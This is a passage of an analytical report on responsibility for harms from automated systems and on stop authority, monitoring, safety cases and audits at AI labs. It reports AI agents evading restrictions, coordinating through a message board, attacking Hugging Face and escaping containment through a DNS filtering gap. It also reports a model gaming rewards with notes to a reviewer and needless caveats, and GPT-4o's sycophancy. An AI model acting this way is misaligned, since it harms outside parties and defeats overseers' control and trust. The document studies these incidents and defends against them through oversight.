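Staff in any large organisation have to rely on one another, but in these cases people had often weakened the safeguard they relied on. Uber depended on an operator's attention after removing the colleague who helped to keep her attentive. Australian officials expected benefit recipients to correct mistaken debts, but asked them for payslips from years earlier. OpenAI checked its GPT-4o update with a live trial that used the same ratings it had trained the model to do well on.

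Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe a similar pattern in Jens Rasmussen's analysis of a ferry accident at Zeebrugge, Belgium. Separate groups made decisions about ship design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, the timetable and the running of the vessel. Each decision could be correct in its own setting, but no group knew how its decisions might interact with the others'.

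In several cases the software also did what people had designed it to do, so testing it against its specification would find nothing wrong. Leveson and colleagues give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft whose legs normally produced a brief false signal as they unfolded. The software's engineers had been told that such a signal meant the spacecraft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early. MiDAS treated a failure to respond as fraud because Michigan's agency had set that rule.

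In most of the cases, somebody could have found the problem by comparing existing records. Michigan had its appeal results, hospitals had their patients' outcomes, Australian officials had the tribunal's rulings, and Anthropic had transcripts of its tests. This counts against applying Perrow's explanation here, since he thought the worst systems were too complicated for anyone to foresee how they would fail. The GPT-4o update is a partial exception, because OpenAI had no measurements of sycophancy and would have had to create a test.

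### How far "nobody chose it" holds

The claim is weakest for Robodebt, where two officials misled others and senior people carried on despite repeated legal warnings. Some of them had strong reasons to suspect that they were taking money unlawfully, though this does not show that anyone wanted to.

People at Michigan's agency deliberately chose the rule that caused the harm, although most of them probably did not understand how often it would be wrong.

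The two OpenAI cases fall in the middle. Before the breach of Hugging Face, staff saw agents getting around their restrictions and let the tests continue. They accepted some risk, but there is no sign that they expected an attack on another company. Whoever approved the GPT-4o update also set aside a warning, though a much vaguer one.

At Uber, different people knew about different dangers, and there is no evidence that anyone had connected them. Epic and most hospitals could have tested the sepsis model better, but no one has proven that the model injured patients. The claim that no single decision-maker chose the harm is strongest for Anthropic's tests, because neither company knew that the machines were online, though a simple check would have revealed it.

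The answer also changes over time within a case. In 2015 an Australian official could honestly believe that averaging was lawful, but by 2018 this was much harder. OpenAI withdrew its worst version of GPT-4o within days, but until August it kept a version that its chief executive had called too sycophantic. More than 100 organisations were still using the original sepsis model four years after the Michigan study. Each decision to carry on is usually harder to excuse than the one before, because people have had more chances to notice the harm.

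This ranking partly reflects how thoroughly each case was investigated. A royal commission could compel officials to hand over documents about Robodebt. Before those documents became public, a judge had thought a "stuff-up" was the more likely explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic have largely decided for themselves what to publish about their employees' decisions, which may be part of why their cases look more innocent.

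### Two general arguments from 2026

Two papers published in 2026 argue that AI companies are prone to kinds of failure familiar from accident research. Barkett and colleagues name four mechanisms: production pressure, structural secrecy, false assurance from earlier success, and the erosion of independent oversight. They trace these through the *Challenger* disaster, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, then look for them at frontier labs.

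The two Boeing crashes are their main example of weak oversight. Boeing put larger engines on an existing aircraft because designing a new one would have been slower and more expensive. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down to compensate. During development, Boeing gave this software more control over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor. On both flights, the software responded to faulty readings by repeatedly forcing the nose down, and the pilots could not override it.

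The Federal Aviation Administration had left much of the safety analysis to Boeing employees, and its managers had overruled concerns raised by the agency's engineers. Barkett and colleagues see a similar arrangement at frontier labs, which write their own safety policies, run most of the evaluations and decide whether the results allow a release.

This comparison is persuasive because outsiders can check much of it against the labs' published policies. The evidence for the other mechanisms is thinner. The paper claims that people who urge caution at labs now carry the burden of proof, as Thiokol's engineers did. It supports this mostly with general writing about AI races, including a 2014 book, and cites no records of release decisions. It also points to safety researchers who resigned and said their employers put products first. Their accounts matter, but people who resign in protest are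 not a representative sample of staff.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They say they cannot offer a "smoking gun", and that labs may revise their safety policies because they are learning. They propose a way to distinguish learning from getting used to risk. If a lab is learning, its revisions should follow new safety findings. If it is getting used to risk, they should follow competitors' moves and become more permissive. The revisions are public, so researchers could test this now, but the paper does not.

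The six cases are better evidence for structural secrecy than for normalization of deviance, which requires people to depart from standards repeatedly without visible harm. Uber's tolerance of phone use fits that pattern, as does OpenAI's response to its agents over a few weeks. But MiDAS and Robodebt were faulty from the start, and the GPT-4o update lasted only days. Arizona, hospitals and the labs also had little independent oversight to begin with, so it could hardly have eroded.

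Kroll and colleagues give a broader account, listing six lessons that they think AI developers have not learned from earlier disasters. Organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over caution, keep staff in a permanent rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators and users. One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank. When a test by its risk department showed that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank, the department changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses linked to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank.

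Kroll and colleagues also give an example of software companies doing better. Many large internet companies practise *site reliability engineering*, in which managers agree in advance how much failure a service may have. If the service uses up this "error budget", engineers can delay new features without having to argue for the delay again. Kroll and colleagues think this works because leaders have committed themselves beforehand and made the rule hard to override. But outages quickly hurt the company, while most of the harm in the six cases fell on other people. Kroll and colleagues accept that regulation or outside pressure may be necessary where a company's interests conflict with safety.

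Their evidence is mostly illustrations. They picked examples in which earlier research had already identified the relevant factor, so the examples cannot show how much each factor matters. They also did not observe decisions inside an AI company. Their short account of the Uber crash presents the operator as a moral crumple zone but does not mention that a television show was playing on her phone.

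### Hindsight

Anyone who studies these cases already knows how they ended. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper, found that people who had learned the outcome of an event thought that outcome had been more likely and changed their view of which facts were relevant. In further experiments, the effect persisted when he asked people to ignore the outcome or to judge as someone who did not know it. This is a serious problem for Thompson's standard of negligent ignorance, which requires an investigator to judge as if they did not know the outcome.

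An investigator can reduce the bias by relying on what people wrote before the harm and asking whether it gave reason to act at the time. The 2014 legal advice on Robodebt clearly did, since the lawyers were interpreting a statute and their doubts did not depend on later events. The message board that OpenAI's staff found in June also did, because it was a reason to stop the test even if no attack had followed.

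The unease about GPT-4o is less certain evidence, because testers may often feel that an update is slightly off, and outsiders do not know how many such updates turned out well. Memories can also be unreliable. Michigan's head of policy testified years later that he had opposed the fraud rules, and OpenAI employees described their early concerns to reporters after the update had become notorious. Both accounts may be true, but dated emails from the time would be better evidence.

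### Studying only disasters

Another objection is that researchers study organisations that had disasters and overlook those that behaved the same way without harm. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020) consider accidents the most interesting but least useful things for safety researchers to study. They argue that nobody can tell what made an accident unusual by studying that accident alone, and want researchers to observe ordinary work instead.

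Suppose that 1% of organisations have a disaster in a given period, and that 90% of those were under strong production pressure beforehand. If 85% of the other organisations were under the same pressure, finding it raises the chance of a disaster only slightly, from 1% to

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.85) ≈ 1.06%.

If only 20% of the others were under pressure, the chance would rise to about 4.3%. Studying disasters can provide the 90% figure, but not the figure for organisations that stayed safe. The engineers who debated the *Challenger* launch the night before made a similar mistake by comparing only the flights with damaged seals.

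Barkett and colleagues support their argument with a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it covered, including aviation, healthcare and nuclear power. But if the process is that common, finding it is a weaker warning of disaster, since most organisations in those industries get through most years without one.

Comparisons within a case are more informative. After their security failures, OpenAI reran its hacking test with different instructions and software, and Anthropic restarted its models partway through an incident. Nobody can rerun NASA's decision to launch *Challenger*. These experiments show a good deal about why the agents acted as they did, but very little about why people left the tests unwatched.

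### Normal accidents and high reliability

Silvast and Kelman (2013) give two reasons in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* why Perrow's theory of normal accidents is hard to refute. However long a system runs without such an accident, one could still happen later. Whether an accident counts as "normal" also depends on where an analyst draws the boundaries of the system. They would still teach the theory to people who design and run technology, because society does not behave as though it were true.

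Leveson and colleagues think parts of Perrow's theory can be tested and fail the test. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as both complex and tightly coupled, but no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and airliners rarely crash. He rated manufacturing and mining as less prone to such accidents, although refineries, chemical plants and mines have often been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems' complexity and coupling by how often they had accidents, which would make his argument circular.

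In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins argues that the theory covers only a very small class of accidents and defines its main concepts poorly. In *Issues in safety science*, he goes further and concludes that it explains no real accident.

Research on *high-reliability organisations*, such as aircraft carriers with long safety records, points the other way. Bourrier's *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* credits this work, by a group based in Berkeley, California, with reinvigorating the study of high-risk organisations. The researchers found staff who constantly looked for signs of failure, distrusted simple explanations and deferred to whoever had the relevant experience. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor could call off a landing.

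However, these researchers chose organisations with good records, so their sample was skewed in the opposite direction from a study of only disasters. Leveson and colleagues add that the organisations had unusual advantages. They understood their technology almost completely, it changed slowly, and safety rarely conflicted with their other goals. For example, an aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone flights in bad weather.

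A sailor can also call off a landing safely because there is usually little other traffic near a carrier. At a busy airport, a pilot who calls off a landing may come too close to an aircraft taking off. Frontier labs have few of these advantages, because they do not fully understand their models, change them often, and compete to release them.

Engineers can choose how closely the parts of a system are connected, which is Leveson and colleagues' most useful point for AI. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, could communicate across tests that should have been separate, and Anthropic's test machines had an internet connection that most of its tests did not need. These were correctable faults in particular designs, so the breaches were not inevitable.

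Leveson's approach is not well tested either. Rae and colleagues say that her accident model has hardly changed since 2004, and that nobody has found a case where it and a rival model make different testable predictions.

### Whether blaming the system excuses people

Explaining a harm as a failure of the system can excuse the individuals in it. Thompson noticed this in the 9/11 Commission's report, which used impersonal phrases such as "Information was not shared". A reader could not tell who had failed to share it, or whose job needed to change.

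Thompson recommends describing an outcome as specifically as possible. It may be impossible to hold one person responsible for the whole attack on Hugging Face, but someone advised on 27 June that the test did not need to stop. Investigators can ask what that person knew and what alternatives they had. Thompson insists that investigators know who made which decision, but not that they publish the names.

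This is compatible with the blameless investigations that Anthropic and Kroll et al. favour, as long as those investigations still establish who decided what. Kroll et al. also advise investigators to generally assume that people acted in good faith. That is a sensible starting point, but Robodebt shows why investigators must be willing to abandon it.

Thompson's study of the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill connects individual duties with the design of an organisation. The US agency that regulated offshore drilling was also supposed to promote it, and the government later divided the agency to separate these tasks. Uber's head of operations had a similar conflict between running the tests and judging their safety. Separating such jobs adds people to the system, which might seem to worsen the problem of many hands, but Thompson answers that the additional people would have oversight as their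 only duty.

People also disagree about responsibility because they use the word in different ways. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes causing a harm, having duties attached to a role, being legally liable and deserving moral blame. These don't always go together. In Michigan, the state paid a settlement while two senior officials were immune from the claims against them. In the paper's framework, an AI system can cause harm and have tasks, but it cannot be liable or blameworthy because it cannot choose to act differently. That reason is more debatable after the attack on Hugging Face, which some of OpenAI's agents joined and others refused to join.

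On one account of causation, an act is a cause of harm if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. Suppose a release needs two approvals and three managers approve it. No single approval was indispensable, because the other two would have been enough. But each belongs to a pair in which both approvals were necessary, so all three count as causes of the release.

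Computing gives people further ways to avoid answering for harm. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies them to machine learning. One barrier is the problem of many hands, which has grown because developers now build on models that many other people made.

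Another barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as unavoidable. That view is more plausible in machine learning, where even a good model makes some mistakes. If developers promise that a skin cancer detector will be 94% accurate, they can describe any wrong diagnosis as expected. But this defence would not work for MiDAS or Robodebt, because people chose the rules that produced the errors.

A third barrier is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The last is ownership without liability, in which companies own software but use their terms of service to deny responsibility for it. OpenAI made this kind of argument when it cited its terms of use in response to the Raine family's lawsuit.

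Cooper and colleagues also adopt the political scientist Mark Bovens's view that accountability requires a *forum*, a person or body that can demand an explanation, judge it and possibly impose penalties. They argue that people harmed by a blameworthy act almost always deserve a place in that forum. Robodebt's victims could eventually tell a royal commission what had happened to them. Patients whose sepsis Epic's model missed had no comparable forum, and most probably never learned that their hospital was using the model.

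## Stop authority, release reviews and safety cases inside frontier labs

Some of OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update but had no agreed way to hold it back. They lacked *stop authority*, the recognised power of a named person or team to halt work without the agreement of those who want it to continue. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's hacking test continue in June 2026 may have lacked it too.

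OpenAI and Anthropic have since changed how they stop, approve and check their work. Most of these changes are only months old, and outsiders know about them mainly from the labs themselves.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI promised clearer rules on stopping and restarting tests. The rules are also meant to specify when staff must escalate a concern and which teams must respond. The company did not name the people who would hold these powers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) was more specific about severe alerts.

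At OpenAI, detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated systems that examine the model's actions and reasoning. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are paged. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

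The people who want to continue now have to prove their case, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that *Challenger* was not ready to fly. Paging three teams at once also makes structural secrecy less likely, because researchers may see why an exchange of messages between agents matters even if security staff do not.

The rule would probably have stopped the hacking test on 27 June, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. The on-call staff could not have shown that the alert was false, because they had already found the agents' message board. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and staff who thought the message board was harmless might not have put it in that category.

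A rule like this will interrupt a lot of harmless work. If only one severe alert in 50 is real, pausing every time is still worthwhile as long as an unchecked incident would do more than 50 times as much harm as a needless pause. An attack on another company plausibly would. The greater danger is that people who have dismissed 49 false alarms may dismiss the next alert too quickly, as hospital staff came to ignore the sepsis alerts.

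### What happened on 20 September

An incident soon tested the new arrangements. On 20 September an OpenAI agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued until someone stopped it by hand.

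| Date of alert | What staff did | Time before they began stopping the work |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Advised that the test did not need to stop | They did not stop it |
| 19 July | Stopped the hacking tests | About five and a half hours |
| 20 September | Stopped the run by hand | About two and a half hours |

This was better than in the summer, when agents reached the internet for weeks before anyone stopped them. But if the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff took about five times as long as it allows.

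OpenAI later described a more reliable way to stop a run. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system now connects every research job that runs a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also halts if the central system fails. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the system acts on the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into their program.

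The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to stop, and most of the delay on 20 September came before that. OpenAI has removed that decision for one kind of incident. If a monitor detects that a research model has reached the internet, the system now automatically stops the job and pages the security team. Automatic stopping is probably the better remedy wherever a lab can define the forbidden event precisely. It would not have helped with GPT-4o, because nobody had defined how much flattery was too much.

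### Pauses in training

Stopping one run is much less disruptive than stopping a whole training programme, but OpenAI has stopped work on that larger scale more than once. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then decided job by job what could safely resume. In August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it collected more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

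The breach was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might reach the highest category of hacking ability in its safety framework, so the pause was partly preventive.

After the DNS incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It added two independent layers of blocking, according to 日本時事新聞. TechSpot reported that OpenAI would not resume training the model involved and planned to start a new run. OpenAI had done less in early July, when it repaired only the software.

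These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders can stop expensive work and sometimes will. They are weak evidence that lower-level staff have stop authority, because they don't show whether an engineer could halt a run before anything has gone wrong, which is the harder case. The August pause did not prevent the next escape, but the extra monitoring OpenAI introduced around that time may explain why staff learned of the escape so quickly.

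For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine AI companies. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The panel used evidence from before June, so it could not consider OpenAI's later pauses, which show that a company can pause without a firm pledge. But without one, the decision depends on whoever is in charge at the time.

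### Anthropic's freeze on training tasks

In April 2026, before either lab had discovered a break-in, Anthropic stopped part of its work because it could no longer check its training tasks as fast as it created them.

In reinforcement learning, a *training environment* gives a model a task, the tools to attempt it and a way of scoring the result. A loophole in the scoring can lead to reward hacking. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty.

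By spring, Anthropic's automated checks were flagging more suspect environments than staff could assess and fix. The company also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is really doing. For about a month, it froze all changes to its production environments while staff rebuilt the review process and the people who had created the environments tested and repaired them.

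Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments during the freeze, for problems ranging from loopholes to broken tasks. Each one had to pass a new certification before it could enter another training run.

A freeze can clear a review backlog but may not keep it from returning. Suppose teams add 100 environments a week and reviewers can check 80. The backlog grows by 20 a week and reaches 200 after ten weeks. During a four-week freeze, reviewers can check 320, more than enough to clear the backlog. When the freeze ends, the backlog starts to grow again unless the lab reviews faster or builds more slowly.

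More reviewing also helps only if the reviewers judge flags correctly. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some valid flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It has not said why the reviewers made these mistakes. They may have been rushed, or they may have seen so many false alarms that they expected another. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It could also have a second person recheck a sample of dismissals, because mistaken ones are otherwise easy to miss.

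Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents and that the remaining flaws contributed to those that occurred. To test part of this, it trained a model on 80 real environments with known loopholes. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

The experiment is fairly strong evidence that bad environments can make a model dangerous. It is much weaker evidence of how much the freeze reduced the danger, because Anthropic deliberately concentrated the loopholes. A direct test would compare models trained on the ordinary mix of environments before and after the repairs.

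### What Anthropic requires of outside testers

Anthropic's own incidents happened because test machines at its partner Irregular were connected to the internet and neither company had checked. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Under these practices, a test machine may by default connect only to the model, and someone must verify this before every evaluation.

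Before a test, partners should also confirm that each task is solvable and let the model try to escape the test environment, under close supervision and without internet access. If a run exceeds the limits of the exercise during the test, a monitor that has been given those limits should alert a person and end the run.

The isolation check has the clearest connection to a past harm of any measure here, and it takes very few resources. The rule about solvable tasks would have removed one of the pressures in OpenAI's test, where agents mostly discussed tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. But testers may resist this rule, because a lab measuring the limits of a model's ability will often want tasks that nobody is sure the model can do.

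In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during testing. Isolation would not have prevented this, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. For tests that need a connection, Anthropic says it will work with partners to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits.

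Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally and restarted outside testing only once they were in place. An agreement can still fail as before if each company assumes the other has made the check. Naming the person responsible for the check and keeping a record of the result would be a simple precaution.

### Reviews before each stage of use

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch. A model can also do harm without reaching the public, as the one that led the attack on Hugging Face did. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders, and requires the model to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

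During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring models, because it does not yet trust their training to prevent harm. When employees start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI therefore first tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions, partly by replaying records of past work by OpenAI's coding agent. The Future of Life Institute had urged OpenAI to assess these risks before broad internal use rather than after.

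The reviews would still not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because that model was in the research stage and the first review comes when a model leaves that stage. Stronger isolation and monitoring during research are more relevant to that case. The reviews matter most for a model being prepared for release, like GPT-4o.

It is also unclear how much power the reviewers have. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, may examine decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. But the Future of Life Institute found that the company's leaders can override the advisory group, and recommended ending that power. That would leave the group with influence but no stop authority while the power remains. Its objections may still matter if the board's committee learns of every override and questions it.

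Production pressure can weaken a review even when nobody overrides it. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in an October essay that the company rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. This is one former employee's judgement, but few people had seen as many launches from the inside. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

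### Safety cases

Release reviewers who receive only a list of test results have to work out for themselves whether it includes the right tests, which was the problem with GPT-4o. A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety-critical industries have historically used such arguments (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

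Suppose a lab wants to run a hacking test and claims that the test cannot harm outsiders. The lab might support this with three smaller claims: the test machines cannot reach the internet, a monitor would detect it if one did, and staff would stop the run before it caused damage. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as a record that someone tried to reach the internet from a test machine on the morning of the test and failed. Anthropic would have had no such record to support the first claim. OpenAI could not have supported the second, because it had not turned on its monitors for those tests.

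In late September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how the review of a training run should work. After a team writes its safety case, another team member looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice president of research, and any one of them can veto the run.

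Under OpenAI's guidelines, an approved run should pause automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert. Staff should also have a plan to pause all affected runs if they discover something that undermines the safety case, such as a new security weakness. The senior leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants this to count in performance reviews. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

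This plan would have prevented several of the steps that led to the July case. The discovery in late May that agents were going online would have undermined any claim that they were isolated, and under the guidelines that should have led to a pause. A named leader would also have had a reason to ask about such discoveries. But the May warning might still not have reached that leader, who could not have acted without it.

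The engineer Nancy Leveson criticised safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), arguing that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. OpenAI's dissent report is a sensible answer because it makes someone responsible for finding flaws. Its value depends on whether the author has enough time and independence to do that well.

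### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people aboard died. The fire most likely started when escaped fuel touched a very hot pipe. The design had contained this danger for decades, which makes it a clear example of a latent condition.

Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer BAE Systems drew up the Nimrod fleet's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined it in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and called it "a lamentable job from start to finish." He thought a careful safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

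Haddon-Cave traced the failure largely to the assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, which led the people involved to treat the safety case as paperwork. When BAE Systems presented the work as finished, it had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and it did not tell its customer how many remained. QinetiQ, an independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

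He proposed keeping the method but renaming the documents "risk cases", to remind authors that they were looking for danger. He also wanted the documents to be short and easy to understand. He criticised ten people by name, and Thompson would probably have approved of that.

OpenAI's guidelines contain a partial defence against each of these failures. The training team has to answer written objections, and it is harder to answer an objection without reading it than to sign a form without reading it. The internal oversight committee is meant to see the safety case, and auditors should have enough access to verify it. However, QinetiQ was also meant to provide an independent check, and that check failed because the people involved did not take it seriously.

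AI developers have less excuse than the Nimrod's engineers for assuming that a system is safe anyway, because each new model has a short track record. They also have less time, since a lab may need to revise its safety argument several times during one training run, while BAE Systems worked on an aircraft whose design had barely changed. This makes it tempting to reuse the last safety case with few changes.

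Outsiders could judge the process better if labs reported how often a dissent report or a veto had delayed or changed a run. If the number stayed at zero for years, the reviews would probably be a formality. OpenAI's work on safety cases has also lost one of its leaders. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that Wang co-led that work before the company fired all three in October.

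### Independent checks inside a company

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposes separating the people who check a lab's work from those who want to finish it. His *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023) adapts a model that banks and other large companies use. Research and product teams form the first line and manage the risks of their own work. Risk and compliance specialists form the second, and they advise and challenge those teams. Internal auditors form the third and check whether the other two are doing their jobs.

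In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett proposes auditors who would be independent of senior management and report directly to the board. They would not need to know more about AI than the researchers. An auditor at OpenAI could have asked for a list of all the company's tests and a list of those with monitors, and noticed that the hacking tests were missing from the second.

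Auditors are less useful when a decision has to be made quickly, because they usually examine a process after it has run for some time. They would probably not have been present when OpenAI decided to launch the GPT-4o update, but between launches they could have asked why no evaluation measured a risk that the company's own guidelines mentioned.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows work, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on the auditors' ability. There is also little good evidence that the three-line model reduces risk. Many British banks had it before the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that it had created "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had become blurred, and risk and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people making money.

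A clear written structure is therefore not enough, and some labs may lack even that. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. A 2025 comparison, *All the lab's AI safety plans*, quotes the relevant policy. When a model reaches a warning threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the response plan, "such as" two named safety councils "and/or" a third council at Google. An employee who wanted to stop a release could not tell from this wording which council had to agree, or whether any of them could force a halt.

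Google DeepMind may have clearer rules that it has not published, so the finding does not show that nobody there can stop a release. The index also reflects the judgement of seven experts, who relied largely on public documents and the companies' own survey answers. But stop authority works only if people know who has it, and a company loses little by telling them. The institute recommended that Google DeepMind clarify who makes these decisions, appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit.

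### How NASA's reforms faded

Even well-designed reforms can weaken as memories of the accident that prompted them fade. After *Challenger*, NASA stopped flying for 32 months, redesigned the booster joint and set up a new safety office at its headquarters. It also moved control of the shuttle programme there so that no single centre would run it. The shuttle then completed 87 flights without losing another crew.

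In 1996 NASA returned control of the shuttle programme to the Johnson Space Center, partly to save money. Bryan O'Connor, who directed the programme, objected that this restored the arrangement from before the *Challenger* accident, and he resigned. The programme's purchasing power fell by about 40% over the decade. NASA kept its headquarters safety office, but the office had no direct authority over much of the agency's safety work. The staff who did that work were still funded by the programmes and centres they were checking.

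On 1 February 2003 *Columbia* broke apart as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. The design requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam, but foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which investigators had usable pictures. As with the O-rings, NASA had come to treat the damage as routine.

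Engineers learned of the foam strike the day after launch and tried three times to get pictures of *Columbia*'s wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that managers expected them to prove the pictures were necessary, which they could not do without the pictures. The burden of proof was again on the people who were worried, as it had been the night before the *Challenger* launch 17 years earlier. Safety staff attended the managers' meetings but said little.

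The labs' reforms could fade in the same way. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. That expense is permanent, and it will look more wasteful the longer nothing goes wrong. A lab under competitive pressure could save money by monitoring fewer runs or raising the alert threshold, and either change could seem reasonable at the time. The invented example of five safety layers suggested that the checks most worth protecting are those that deadline pressure cannot weaken.

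The Board recommended an independent technical authority that would control every waiver of a safety requirement. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. Under this rule, Lawrence Mulloy could not have waived the launch constraint on the O-rings himself. By the same standard, a head of research would be a poor sole reviewer of OpenAI's safety cases, but is useful alongside a head of safety who can veto a run without anyone else's agreement.

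## Incident reporting, dissent and outside investigation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had descended too early on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's pilots.

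The United flight was a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are far more common than accidents, and they reveal a danger while there is still time to deal with it. But the people who know about them are often the ones who made the mistake, so they have a reason to keep quiet.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began asking for such reports in 1975. Few pilots wanted to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has since received about two million.

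### How aviation learns from mistakes

Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can write to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) about something that went wrong. At least two analysts read each report, and they can phone the sender with questions. They then remove the identifying details and return the slip with the sender's name, so that NASA keeps no record of who wrote. If a hazard looks urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. NASA publishes anonymised reports in a searchable database.

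FAA rules bar the agency from using a report against its author unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a reported mistake in some other way, it will usually still waive the penalty for someone who reported it within ten days. The mistake must have been unintentional, and the FAA must not have found another violation by the same person in the previous five years.

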